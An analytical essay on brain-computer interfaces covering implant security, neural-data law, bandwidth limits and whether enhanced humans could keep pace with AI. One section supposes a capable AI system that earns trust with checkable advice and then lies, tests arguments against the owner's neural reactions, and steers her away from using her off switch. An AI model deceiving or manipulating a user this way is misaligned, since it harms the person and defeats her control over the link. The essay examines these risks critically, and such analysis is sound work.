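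The electrodes were in Warwick's arm, not his brain, and picked up commands on their way to a healthy hand. He needed practice to recognise the incoming pulses, about two weeks according to his 2020 account but about six according to Warwick (2007). The team removed the implant because the connection through his skin was wearing out, and later tests found no measurable lasting harm.

He describes the precautions briefly: "Security was so tight that we did not tell anyone what we were doing!" Secrecy would not protect a device that thousands of people wear for years, though it may protect a demonstration that lasts an afternoon.

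Warwick also exchanged signals with a volunteer who had two fine needles in a nerve. Whenever one of them closed a hand, the other received a pulse, and both identified every pulse correctly. As the session was breaking up, the volunteer sent Warwick a couple of extra pulses as a private joke or greeting. Warwick was delighted by this "secret" message, but he had not asked for it, and the volunteer could send it because nobody had yet switched off the volunteer's access.

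### Signals from one brain to another

Later teams connected people's brains without surgery. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with three pairs of men, with the sender and receiver in buildings about a mile apart. The sender watched a computer game in which a pirate ship fired rockets at a city, but he had no controls. To fire the city's cannon, he imagined moving his right hand. Electrodes on his scalp detected the change in brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG), and a computer sent a "fire" command over the internet. A magnetic coil beside the receiver's head then stimulated his motor cortex, making his hand jerk upwards and fall back onto a touchpad, which fired the cannon.

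The receiver sat facing a blank wall, listening to music or an audiobook, and could not see the game. The three pairs destroyed 83.3%, 25% and 37.5% of the rockets. They destroyed none when the researchers turned the coil over so that the pulse could not move the receiver's hand. Half the trials showed a friendly supply plane that the sender was supposed to spare, and the most successful pair shot down 37.5% of these planes. Most of the failures came from reading the sender's intention, while the stimulation usually worked. For safety, the researchers left at least 20 seconds between pulses, which limited the link to 0.05 bits per second, while Neuralink's best cursor user is more than 200 times faster.

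In the Seattle experiment, whose participants had signed consent forms, the sender decided to move and another man's arm carried out the movement. Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015) point out in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind* that the receivers felt no desire to move their hands. It is a stretch to call this communication, since the receiver learned nothing. *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*, the 2019 paper that proposed a robot for every neuron, mentions a similar experiment in which a person's brain signals steered a cockroach along an S-shaped track through electrodes that stimulated its antennae.

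In other experiments, receivers got a sensation they could interpret. In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies* (2014), Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues describe sending the words "hola" and "ciao" from India to France. Magnetic pulses made the receivers see flashes of light, which they translated using a code agreed in advance.

Stocco and colleagues used flashes to play a guessing game. One player knew which of eight objects was the answer, and the other had three yes-or-no questions to find it. The first player answered by looking at one of two lights that flickered at different rates, which EEG can tell apart. A "yes" made the second player see a flash. The five pairs found the object in 72% of games, compared with 18% when the link was not working. The researchers concede that the pairs could presumably have won every game by talking. The first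 player's signals produced the right answer 93.5% of the time, and the second player read the answer correctly 94% of the time. Each answer therefore had about an 88% chance of getting through correctly, and all three had about a 68% chance, close to the observed 72%.

### Leaks, unwanted stimulation and blocked devices

A neural device can reveal private information even if nobody can read thoughts from it. Warwick's wife wore jewellery that glowed blue when signals from his implant suggested he was calm and flashed red when he got excited. In his 2007 talk, he imagined her at work, seeing it turn red and wondering who he was with.

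EEG headsets sold for games and relaxation cost a few hundred dollars, and outside developers can write apps that use the recordings. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) tested whether such an app could work out facts users had not chosen to share, such as their bank or month of birth. The recordings reduced the uncertainty by roughly 15% to 40% on average, compared with random guessing. For month of birth, this is like narrowing twelve equally likely months to between four and eight.

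That is only partial information, though a thief could combine it with other clues. Lange, Massart and colleagues studied the same question using PIN codes in *Side-Channel Attacks Against the Human Brain* and found that an attacker would probably recover part of a code but would struggle to recover all of it. Both studies used EEG, so we can infer little from them about implants, which record clearer signals from a much smaller area. The risk is simpler with an implant that decodes speech, because anyone who intercepts its output can read what the owner says.

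Unwanted stimulation could do more damage. Changing someone's mood or appetites does not require knowing the neural code, although nobody can write a belief into a brain. Warwick describes experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a button. The rats kept pressing it even when they were starving and could have had food. When doctors switch on a brain implant, some patients with depression feel as though a black cloud were leaving them. Stimulation for Parkinson's disease has also set off mania or compulsive gambling in some patients. Someone who controlled an implant's settings could therefore change what a patient wanted without knowing what the patient was thinking.

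In Scientific American's *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, Susan Schneider warns that implants linked to the cloud could give dictatorships "the ultimate mind control device". Such control is well beyond current technology, and an implant that only records brain activity could not stimulate the brain. But a government would not need to control dissidents' opinions if it could use implants to make them listless.

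Some people might welcome outside influence. The artist Neil Harbisson, who was born colour-blind, has a camera attached to his skull that turns colours into vibrations. BBC Science Focus' *Rise of the cyborgs* describes his plan to sell access to it, which would let buyers send colours to his head and give them "permission to alter my perception of reality". He intended to use non-fungible tokens, digital certificates that a buyer can usually resell, so he might not know who had access a year later, even though he would have agreed to the arrangement.

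Blocking a device is the crudest attack, and its effect depends on what the owner needs the device for. If someone jams an implant that controls a cursor, the owner may be unable to use a computer for an afternoon. A man who speaks through his implant would be unable to talk, and a patient whose implant treats severe Parkinson's disease might become unable to move. A criminal could demand money to restore the service.

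### What researchers have found in real implants

Neurosurgeons and security researchers began taking these risks seriously well before anyone received a Neuralink implant. In 2016 Laurie Pycroft and colleagues at Oxford used the word "brainjacking" for unauthorised control of a brain implant, and argued that an attacker could cause pain, impair movement or alter a patient's emotions. They analysed possible attacks but did not carry any out.

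In 2018 Eduard Marin and colleagues at KU Leuven in Belgium examined a widely used commercial neurostimulator and found that it exchanged wireless messages with the doctor's programming unit without encrypting them or checking who had sent them. An attacker would have needed to be fairly near the patient. An implant connected to the internet through a phone loses that accidental protection unless its designers replace it.

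Nobody has publicly documented a criminal attack on a person's brain implant. Such implants are still rare, and stealing a bank password is easier and pays better, so the lack of documented attacks is only weak evidence that the devices are secure. Since 2023, American regulators have required companies that apply to sell a medical device with an internet connection to show how they will find and fix security flaws. In 2025 a group at Yale, including the philosopher Luciano Floridi, recommended that future brain implants encrypt their data, verify every software update and stay off the network when they do not need it.

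### What a security protocol would have to guarantee

These findings suggest that Vita-More's protocol would have to verify the identity of anyone contacting the device (authentication) and encrypt what the device sent. Each party should have only the access it needs. A physiotherapist might see how often a patient moves her hand without being able to change the stimulation, and a doctor might change it only within limits fixed in the hardware. The owner would need an off switch that worked without the network. As much processing as possible should take place on the implant or on a device she carries, so that raw recordings of her brain never leave those devices.

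An off switch needs care, because stopping suddenly can itself be dangerous. Instead of stopping, a stimulator for Parkinson's disease should presumably return to the last settings the patient's doctor approved and accept no new ones until it is reconnected.

Strict authentication can also prevent the instant access needed in an emergency, a tension Gladden notes. If a woman with an implant collapses abroad, a doctor who has never met her may need to adjust it within minutes, and she cannot give him a password. A master key for all doctors would solve this problem, but it could be stolen. Requiring the doctor to hold a piece of equipment against her head would be safer, because a remote attacker could not do that.

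Erin Kunz's team at Stanford has already built one kind of local control. The team worried that its decoder for imagined speech might broadcast private thoughts, so they programmed it to stay locked until the user imagined the phrase "chitty chitty bang bang", which it recognised with more than 98% accuracy. This is a sensible safeguard, but it protects the user only while the decoder is locked.

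The text on the Lifeboat Foundation website lists Vita-More's contradiction detectors alongside the security protocol, as if they also protected remote access to the brain. They might catch an obvious lie sent over the network, but they would also raise an alarm whenever the owner learned she had been wrong.

### When the other party has permission

These measures are designed mainly to keep intruders out. But advocates such as Musk want people to connect their brains to AI, and Warwick told Scientific American that those without implants would be at a disadvantage because they could not communicate with "superintelligent machines". Someone who got an implant for that purpose would be connecting to the machine by choice, so it would not be an intruder.

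| Safeguard | Against an intruder | Against a far more capable system with permission |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Keeps strangers out | No protection, since the system has valid credentials |
| Encryption | Stops eavesdroppers | No protection, since the system is the intended recipient |
| Fixed limits on stimulation | Reduce the harm from a break-in | Prevent direct injury, but not persuasion |
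| Off switch | Ends the attack | Works if the owner wants to use it |
| Local processing | Leaves less to steal | Limits what the system can learn, if it cannot change the software |

An experiment with three connected brains helps to explain why permission is a problem. In *BrainNet*, Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2019) asked two senders to advise a receiver, through flashes of light, whether to rotate a falling block in a game like Tetris. The receiver could not see the gap that the block had to fill. The five groups got 81.25% of the blocks right on average, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In each group, the software secretly reversed one sender's advice in 10 of the 16 trials, and the receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

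This is encouraging, but the receivers saw the result of every trial, and the bad sender was wrong most of the time. A capable AI system trying to mislead someone would do better to give her good advice whenever she could check it. She would come to trust it, with good reason, and could not tell if it once lied about something beyond her understanding. Jiang and colleagues mention malicious senders only as a subject for future research.

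Forbidding the system to stimulate the owner's brain would help, but a system that could read her reactions might still influence her through an ordinary screen. It might try several versions of an argument, see which one made her anxious or eager, and continue with that one. People already influence one another by watching faces, but an implant might reveal much more than a face does, and the owner would have no comparable information about the system.

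The off switch has a similar weakness, because it relies on the owner's judgement, which the system would be influencing. Even a working switch would not protect her if the system had led her not to want to use it. She might also depend so heavily on the link for her work that disconnecting would feel like an injury.

Local processing seems the most useful of these measures. If the implant released only finished commands, such as "open this file", it would reveal little more about the user to the system than a keyboard could. But the implant would then offer her little more than a keyboard does. The close symbiosis that Musk has described needs a lot of information to flow both ways, so the most protective precautions would also make the merge least worthwhile.

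A defender of the merge could reply that a second AI system should guard the link and block manipulation by the first. That might well work if the second system were trustworthy and about as capable as the first. But the implant's owner would then rely on a safe AI system to protect her from an unsafe one, and part of the reason for the implant was to avoid relying on machines to behave well.

### When the maker stops supporting an implant

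The company that made an implant usually has the most access to it, and that company may fail. Second Sight, a California firm, sold the Argus II, which gave some sight to people with a hereditary disease of the retina. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to a processor that the user wore, which sent signals to 60 electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received the device. Second Sight discontinued it in 2019, then nearly collapsed in 2020 and laid off most of its staff.

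IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 how this affected users. When Jeroen Perk's processor broke, Second Sight could not repair it, so he had to look for a spare among doctors and other patients. Ross Doerr needed a brain scan to check for a tumour, but could not find out from the company whether the scanner was safe with his implant. Both problems arose because nobody had a duty to maintain the electronics in the users' eyes, not because of a hacker.

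Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with epilepsy, had the opposite experience. Her implant warned her of approaching seizures, and she came to think of it as part of herself. After its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, doctors removed it in 2013, although she had tried to buy it.

A company's closure is more dangerous when its implants are connected to a network, because nobody fixes newly discovered flaws in their software. An implant that was secure when it was put in can later become insecure. If another company buys the business, it may gain the power to update the implant and perhaps years of recordings. Regulators could require makers to pay into a fund for continued support and to deposit their software and designs with a third party. These measures would have helped Perk, though someone would still have to employ engineers who understood the designs.

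### What the law protects

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to say that scientific and technological development must respect people's physical and psychological integrity, and that the law must especially protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. It was the first country to do so.

The provision soon reached the courts. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had campaigned for it, bought an EEG headset from the American company Emotiv. Emotiv stored his recordings in its cloud, and he could not export them without a paid licence. The company argued that he had accepted its terms and that it used only anonymised data for research. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in his favour. It held that such research needed his specific consent, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to examine the product.

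The United States has no federal law specifically about neural data, but at least four states have extended their privacy laws to cover it. Colorado and California did so in 2024 and Montana in 2025, and Connecticut's law took effect in July 2026. Their definitions differ. California's law covers measurements of both the central and the peripheral nervous system, so it would include recordings from a nerve implant like Warwick's. Connecticut's law covers only the central nervous system, so it would exclude them. Colorado's law protects data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, so it might not cover a firm that studied its customers' moods without trying to identify them. California lets people limit what a company does with their neural data, while Colorado and Connecticut generally require the company to get consent first.

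Schneider worried that without such laws companies would sell people's thoughts "to the highest bidder". The state laws address that worry, but they cover signals entering the nervous system much less than information leaving it. They also rely heavily on consent, which an owner might give in a few seconds when she sets up the device, long before she could know what an AI system would do with the data.

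UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader. It asks governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought as well as data, advises against using neurotechnology on children except for treatment, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. It also covers attempts to manipulate people through their neural data, which is closer to the danger from a system that already has permission. Governments are not required to follow the recommendation.

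## Whether an enhanced brain could keep pace with machines

A secure link between a brain and a computer would help a person keep pace with machines only if it made her much more capable, and did so before the machines had moved further ahead. To argue that it would make her much more capable, advocates usually appeal to bandwidth, the amount of information a channel carries per second. They offer much less support for the claim that it would do so in time.

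### Bits against terabits

Musk calls the slowness of speech and writing a "bandwidth problem", according to Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in August 2024, he estimated that a person communicates at less than one bit per second, averaged over a day. He reasoned that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. He said that because AI can communicate at terabits (trillions of bits) per second, talking to a person would be "like talking to a tree" for a machine.

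His daily figure is about right, although a token usually carries more than one bit. In 2007 Matthias Mehl and colleagues found that American students spoke about 16,000 words a day. At five bits a word, a common rough estimate for English, that is 80,000 bits a day, or 0.93 bits per second. But the average includes hours when people are asleep, listening or have nothing to say, and a faster channel would not give them more to say.

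The comparison with terabits is more misleading because computers move raw data at terabits per second, whereas Musk's figure for people counts only meaningful output. A language model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words, or 375 bits by the same estimate. That is about 37 times faster than an expert typist, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, but the lead is still far smaller than a trillion to one.

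Fortune (2024) reported that Musk also predicted that within a year or two someone with a Neuralink implant would beat professional gamers by reacting faster. This concerns delay, which is different from bandwidth. People take about 200 milliseconds to react to a flash of light. The command takes roughly 20 of those to travel from the motor cortex to the hand, and the muscles need a few tens more to move a finger. An implant that read the command in the cortex might therefore save a quarter of the total, which could be enough to win a shooting game but would not help much with understanding a contract.

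### Where the figure of ten bits per second comes from

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have made the best-known case that the channel is not what slows people down. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected measurements of how fast people take in or produce information that matters to a task. They start with an expert typist who copies 120 words a minute:

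2 words per second × 5 letters per word × 1 bit per letter = 10 bits per second

A letter of English text carries only about one bit because a reader can often guess it from the letters before it. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters.

Slow fingers might explain why typing is slow, so Zheng and Meister also look at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. These competitors study the cube before turning it, which separates perception from most of the movement. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One record holder needed about 5.5 seconds to do this, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. The best solvers spend about as long studying the cube as turning it, which suggests that their hands are not the main constraint.

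| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high level | About 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Playing StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | About 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |

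Ten is a round number, and *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should combine words and images, calls it contested. The two figures for spoken language differ by a factor of three, and much of the gap probably comes from the method. The study of 17 languages measured how surprising each syllable was given only the one before it. A listener can also use the rest of the conversation to predict the next syllable, so she learns less from each one than the study assumed.

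Even 50 bits per second would be far less than the senses collect. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second, so an eye's six million cones can transmit about 1.6 billion. The optic nerve passes on at most 100 million. The typist produces ten bits per second, about what a single neuron in her cortex can transmit.

Many people find this hard to believe because the world looks richly detailed. Zheng and Meister reply that we see sharply only near the centre of our gaze, and don't notice because we can look at anything we wonder about. They also consider whether the brain absorbs more without our awareness. In one experiment, kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their visual cortex adapted. If the kittens fully learned that lines came in a 40-degree range instead of 180, they learned log₂(180 ÷ 40), or about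 two bits. But this calculation covers only one simple statistic, and a child who learns to recognise hundreds of faces has presumably stored much more than two bits.

A low bit rate also does not mean that little thinking took place. A judge who was equally likely to convict or acquit conveys one bit by saying "guilty", even if she spent weeks on the evidence. This further weakens Musk's argument, because if most of the time goes into reaching a decision, communicating it faster saves little time.

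### What a wider channel would improve

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that implants would lead to superintelligence. He noted that the eye sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the visual cortex is very good at extracting meaning from them. *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, lists his other reasons: the surgery is risky, the brain probably has bottlenecks elsewhere, and different brains have no common format for storing concepts.

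Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, point out that screens already bring the internet into the brain through the eyes. They make this point in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). To improve on reading, an implant would have to fit new information into what its owner already knows and believes.

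In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) examines where more bandwidth helps. He distinguishes the number of signals a device can record, the brain states software can tell apart, and what a person means to express. More electrodes greatly improve the first two. But a word can become active in someone's language system without being the word she chooses, so she still has to select and endorse her words. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first and diminishing returns later. He also reports a half-joking remark by Zheng and Meister that a very advanced Neuralink might convey language about as fast as a telephone.

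Patients can still gain a lot before they reach that point. Casey Harrell, who speaks through an implant at about 56 words a minute, produces 4.7 bits per second on Zheng and Meister's measure, compared with 13 for someone giving a presentation at a comfortable pace. A perfect device could nearly triple his rate. But Neuralink's record for cursor control, 11.32 bits per second, is already close to what healthy people manage at most tasks, so cursor control may be near a ceiling.

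In *The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, Paradromics objects that Zheng and Meister's conclusion depends on ten bits per second capturing everything that matters. Paradromics sells high-bandwidth implants, so it has an interest in the answer, but part of its case does not depend on Zheng and Meister being wrong. Jiang explains that a decoder may need vast amounts of noisy neural data to recover a single slow stream of intentions accurately. A company can therefore have good reason to build an implant with thousands of channels even if its user will never express more than a few dozen bits per second. Jiang also accepts that the brain might contain a faster inner stream of plans that ordinary behaviour never reveals. Nobody has found one, and the Rubik's cube results count somewhat against it.

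Mijail Serruya, a neurologist who has worked on brain implants since the early 2000s, makes a different argument against the idea in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026). Serruya writes that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo", because bonobos have eyes, ears and hands much like ours but lack our brain architecture.

This is a good reply to the claim that extra channels alone make a brain cleverer. It is less effective against Musk's proposal to connect people to a machine that is already clever. A bonobo linked to a capable AI system might get a great deal done, but the AI system would do nearly all of the work.

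Musk seems fairly comfortable with such an arrangement. He told Fridman that people might remain useful as a "source of will", while AI worked to satisfy their desires. But expressing a wish takes hardly any bandwidth. "Cure my arthritis" has 17 characters, so at ten bits per second it takes less than two seconds to convey. People who contribute only their wishes can type them. If they also contribute reasoning, their slow thinking holds the machine back however fast the link is. Musk conceded in the interview that compressing an idea into a few words may help people find what is essential in it, and that faster communication would probably become more verbose.

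Advocates can accept all this and still argue that quicker recall and a closer connection to computers would help. If a lawyer looks up 50 facts in a four-hour morning and each takes 20 seconds, instant recall would save her about 17 minutes, or 7% of the morning. The real benefit could be larger, because she would lose her train of thought less often and would check things she now doesn't bother to look up. Software that detected her confusion might also explain a point before she asked. These are good reasons to want a better interface, though an earphone or a pair of glasses might provide many of the same benefits. A better interface would make the lawyer better at her job, but it would not stop a machine from becoming much better at it than she is.

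### Amdahl's law and the slow part of a hybrid

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a task has a limited effect if the rest stays slow. Suppose a share *b* of some task must pass through biological thought, and a machine does the remainder *s* times faster than before. Then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ *s*)

If the brain does a fifth of a task and a machine does the rest 100 times faster than the brain would, the whole task runs about 4.8 times faster (1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.008)). Even an infinitely fast machine would make it only five times faster.

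| Speed-up of the machine's part | 20% biological | 5% biological | 1% biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 16.8 | 50 |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 | 19.6 | 91 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 20 | 100 |

An advocate could use the same formula to defend enhancement. An implant that doubled the speed of the biological part would raise the limit in the first column from five to ten, which no improvement to the machine could do. But an employer could get the same result without surgery by leaving the person half as many decisions. A rival firm that removed people from the task altogether would not face the limit.

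The law assumes that the task stays the same size. John Gustafson, another computer scientist, objected in 1988 that people with faster computers usually take on bigger problems. Someone with a team of AI agents could direct a much larger project with the same number of decisions, as the head of a big company does. Her share of the work would shrink and the limit would rise. But each decision would cover more work that she had not examined, so she would keep up with the machines while understanding less of their output.

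*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, similarly concludes that people whose brains are still partly biological would be held back by the speed of the biological component. It also reports an argument by the AI researcher Hugo de Garis that merging is pointless, because the electronic part of a hybrid would come to dwarf the biological part, leaving a mind hardly different from a pure AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this depends on the design, and that an extension built like the original brain and integrated gradually might preserve its owner's values. This addresses the worry about losing one's humanity, but an extension that faithfully reproduces the workings of a slow brain might well be slow too.

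### How well people and AI systems work together

Amdahl's law does not account for whether the human part improves the result. A slow human partner may be worth waiting for if she catches serious mistakes. Nobody has tested people with brain implants as partners for highly capable AI systems, so the closest evidence comes from people who work with AI through ordinary screens.

In October 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with help from AI did better than people working alone. But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation.

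Within this average, teams tended to do better than either partner alone when the person was the stronger one, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI system alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%, because people sometimes overruled the system when it was right. In another, on identifying birds in photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the combination 90%. Results were more encouraging for creative tasks than for decisions, but creative tasks made up only about a tenth of the data.

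This is bad news for the hybrid, since anyone who needs an implant to keep up is by assumption the weaker partner.

Newer studies of medical reasoning mostly fit the pattern. Ethan Goh and colleagues reported in 2024 that 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on difficult diagnoses with a language model's help and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided doctors. In a 2025 study of treatment decisions, 92 doctors benefited from the model but did not significantly outperform it working alone.

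Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford found a much larger loss among the general public in a trial of 1,298 people, published in 2026. Language models working alone identified a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of test cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others ignored a correct suggestion. A faster link would let people mention more symptoms, but they would still need to recognise the right answer.

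The best recent evidence for combining people and machines comes from a 2025 study by Nikolas Zöller and colleagues, which used more than 2,000 medical cases. Software merged independent diagnoses from doctors and several language models. The mixed groups did better than groups of only doctors or only models because doctors and models made different mistakes. So weaker partners can still contribute, but a closer link between them could reduce this benefit. If an implant led doctors to think along with the model instead of judging separately, they would probably start to share its errors.

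All these studies used AI systems that newer models now outperform, so people will be the stronger partner less often unless the tasks also become harder.

### How fast each side is improving

Stevenson and Kording calculated that the number of neurons researchers could record at once doubled about every seven years. The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its usual measure, the time horizon, is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that a stricter version, which requires success 80% of the time, doubled every 4.2 months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) also gave a doubling time of roughly four months.

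Seven years contain 21 four-month periods, so in the time the neuron count doubled once, the length of AI tasks would double 21 times, increasing by a factor of about two million.

That ratio means little, because intelligence does not rise in proportion to either the number of neurons recorded or the length of the tasks a model can complete. The trend in AI also may not last. After 21 more doublings from 16 hours, models would be completing tasks that take one person about 17,000 working years, and nobody has offered a serious reason to expect that. METR already considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, because its current test suite has too few tasks of that length.

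Neuralink's own figures are somewhat more favorable to the human side. If the company met its targets of 3,000 channels in 2026 and 25,000 in 2028, its channel count would double about every eight months. But its best cursor-control score rose only from 8.0 to 11.32 bits per second between May 2024 and October 2026, a rate at which it would take nearly five years to double.

| Quantity | Doubling time |
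|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, 1950s to 2011 | About 7 years |
| Neuralink's channels, on its own targets for 2026 to 2028 | About 8 months |
| Neuralink's best cursor score, 2024 to 2026 | About 5 years |
| Length of tasks AI systems can complete, as estimated in 2026 | About 4 months |

The gap between the second and third rows matters most for the argument. Engineers may well add channels quickly, but they have not shown that users become more capable nearly as fast.

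Brain implants would also be slower to upgrade fully than AI models. A company can replace its AI model overnight, whereas someone with a three-year-old implant can update its software but would need another brain operation to get new electrodes.

### Adding brain tissue

If biological thought is the bottleneck, one response is to add more brain tissue. Some advocates hope to attach brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells, to people's brains. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares this approach with connecting brains to machines, and with doing both.

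Kitamura's model assumes that a decision is authentically a person's own only if her brain does the processing that makes it hers. A computer can add any amount of processing power, but she can exchange only as much information with it as her brain can handle. Her brain's capacity therefore limits how much she can genuinely consent to. This resembles Amdahl's law, under which the part of a task that cannot be sped up limits the speedup of the whole. In Kitamura's model, that part is consent, because it has to stay biological.

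An organoid would raise the limit, because Kitamura counts it as part of the user's brain. He assumes that adding more tissue puts the user's identity at greater risk, so he favours a hybrid that gets some of its power from a machine and needs a smaller organoid. In his model, AI improves exponentially and overtakes first the unaided brain and then the brain with an implant, which leaves organoids and hybrids as the only ways to compete.

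That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. Kitamura assumes that engineers can enlarge organoids without limit and offers no data on whether the added tissue would make anyone more intelligent. He acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly the technology could develop, a serious omission in a race. If a brain started level with AI, had to double its capacity every four months to keep up, and gained capacity in proportion to its volume, it would be 4,096 times its original size after four years. Starting from the human brain's usual 1.2 litres and 20 watts, it would grow to about five cubic metres and consume 82 kilowatts.

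Serruya doubts that the field has properly started. In current demonstrations, a computer encodes information for the organoid and another program decodes its response, and he thinks most of the learning happens in the decoder. He would also like to add tissue to the brain, but he wants that tissue to have organised circuits like a brain's and to develop alongside its host. Tissue that has to develop this way is unlikely to keep pace with machines that improve within months.

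### How long enhancement could keep people in the race

Kurzweil is one of the most enthusiastic supporters of merging brains with computers. But according to Sotala and Yampolskiy, he wrote that this would let people keep pace with AGI for only a couple more decades, because the biological part would eventually become insignificant.

Carl Shulman (2023), a researcher who has written widely on the effects of advanced AI, gives a much shorter estimate in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*. He thinks the available enhancements would let people keep up for a few weeks or months at most. By then, AI systems would be rapidly improving their successors while human brains stayed much the same, so a hybrid would soon be "basically" an AI system. Like Zheng and Meister, he thinks the bottleneck is the speed of human thought. He also notes that much of the variation in people's abilities arises during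 early brain development, so an implant in an adult would come too late to change it.

The estimates of two decades and two months differ mostly because the two men expect AI to improve at different speeds once it reaches human level. Neither estimate is based on measurements of enhanced people, because no such people exist.

Yudkowsky and Soares think people could not keep up. They compare the project to breeding cyborg horses in 1908 to compete with the Model T. A cyborg horse as fast as a racing car may be possible in principle, but nobody would have built one before the car, or at about the same time. They add that if an enhanced person could control ten computers at once with her mind, an AI could control a million.

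The analogy assumes that building a new intelligence is easier than upgrading an old one. Yudkowsky had earlier argued the same point by comparing designing a Boeing 747 with enlarging a living bird until it could carry passengers. In Sotala and Yampolskiy's opposing analogy, someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. But this mostly supports copying brains into computers and gives little support to implants, which have to improve a brain while it is in use.

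### Enhanced people and AI safety

Yudkowsky and Soares still want people to pursue enhancement. They hope smarter humans could find a way to avoid the danger, even though such people could never compete with a superintelligence directly. On this view, researchers would not have to think as fast as the machine, only work out how to make it safe before anyone switches it on.

Even if enhanced brains couldn't keep pace with machines, the strongest remaining case for enhancement is that, at scale before AGI, it could improve early decisions. Shulman largely accepts this, but thinks people probably won't get much enhancement in time. Genetic methods would take decades to have an effect. The memory implants tested so far did little for patients who already had better recall, so they are a long way from producing better safety researchers.

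Better problem-solving could also bring the danger sooner because, as Sotala and Yampolskiy point out, whatever makes humanity cleverer also makes it easier to develop hazardous technology. An enhanced engineer might use her new abilities to build a more powerful AI system, particularly if that job paid more than safety research. Some of the philosophers they cite would therefore combine cognitive enhancement with moral enhancement, meaning technology that improves people's motives, though it is unclear who would volunteer for it.

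Shulman suggests a use for brain interfaces that would not require making anyone more intelligent. If they could show whether a person was telling the truth, American and Chinese leaders might use them to check each other's sincerity about an AI treaty. This would require a far better decoder than any that exists, and both leaders would have to be willing to use it. A leader could also sincerely intend to keep a treaty and later change his mind.

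### What a pause would change

If governments or companies stopped making machines more capable, enhancement could in principle catch up. The time needed would be the number of doublings in the gap multiplied by the time per doubling. If machines stopped at 1,000 times human ability on some measure, the gap would be about ten doublings. People would need nearly 50 years to close it if they improved as fast as Neuralink's cursor scores. At the rate the company plans to add channels, they would need less than seven years, but only if ability grew as fast as the number of channels.

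*A Path to Human Autonomy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone could hold back progress for even that long. It proposes putting the leading laboratories under government control, and estimates that this would delay progress by two years, or perhaps three. A complete ban on research would require governments to monitor personal computers worldwide, which the essay considers infeasible. It recommends using the delay to keep AI as an obedient tool while people "grow to keep up".

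Enhancement is not really an alternative to restraint, because it needs a long period of restraint to have a chance of keeping pace. Yudkowsky and Soares draw the same conclusion and call for a halt to AI research. Their position at least fits the slow progress of neurotechnology, while the essay's plan works only if that progress becomes much faster.

### Emulations and faster neurotechnology

Whole brain emulations would run on computers, so they would not be limited to biological speed. If an emulation ran 1,000 times faster than the original brain, the limit in the 20% column of the table on Amdahl's law would rise from five to 5,000. This is why Sotala and Yampolskiy consider uploading the most promising form of enhancement. A team of uploaded researchers could do years of work on AI safety in a few days. They could also test changes to their minds on copies and discard the copies that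 went wrong.

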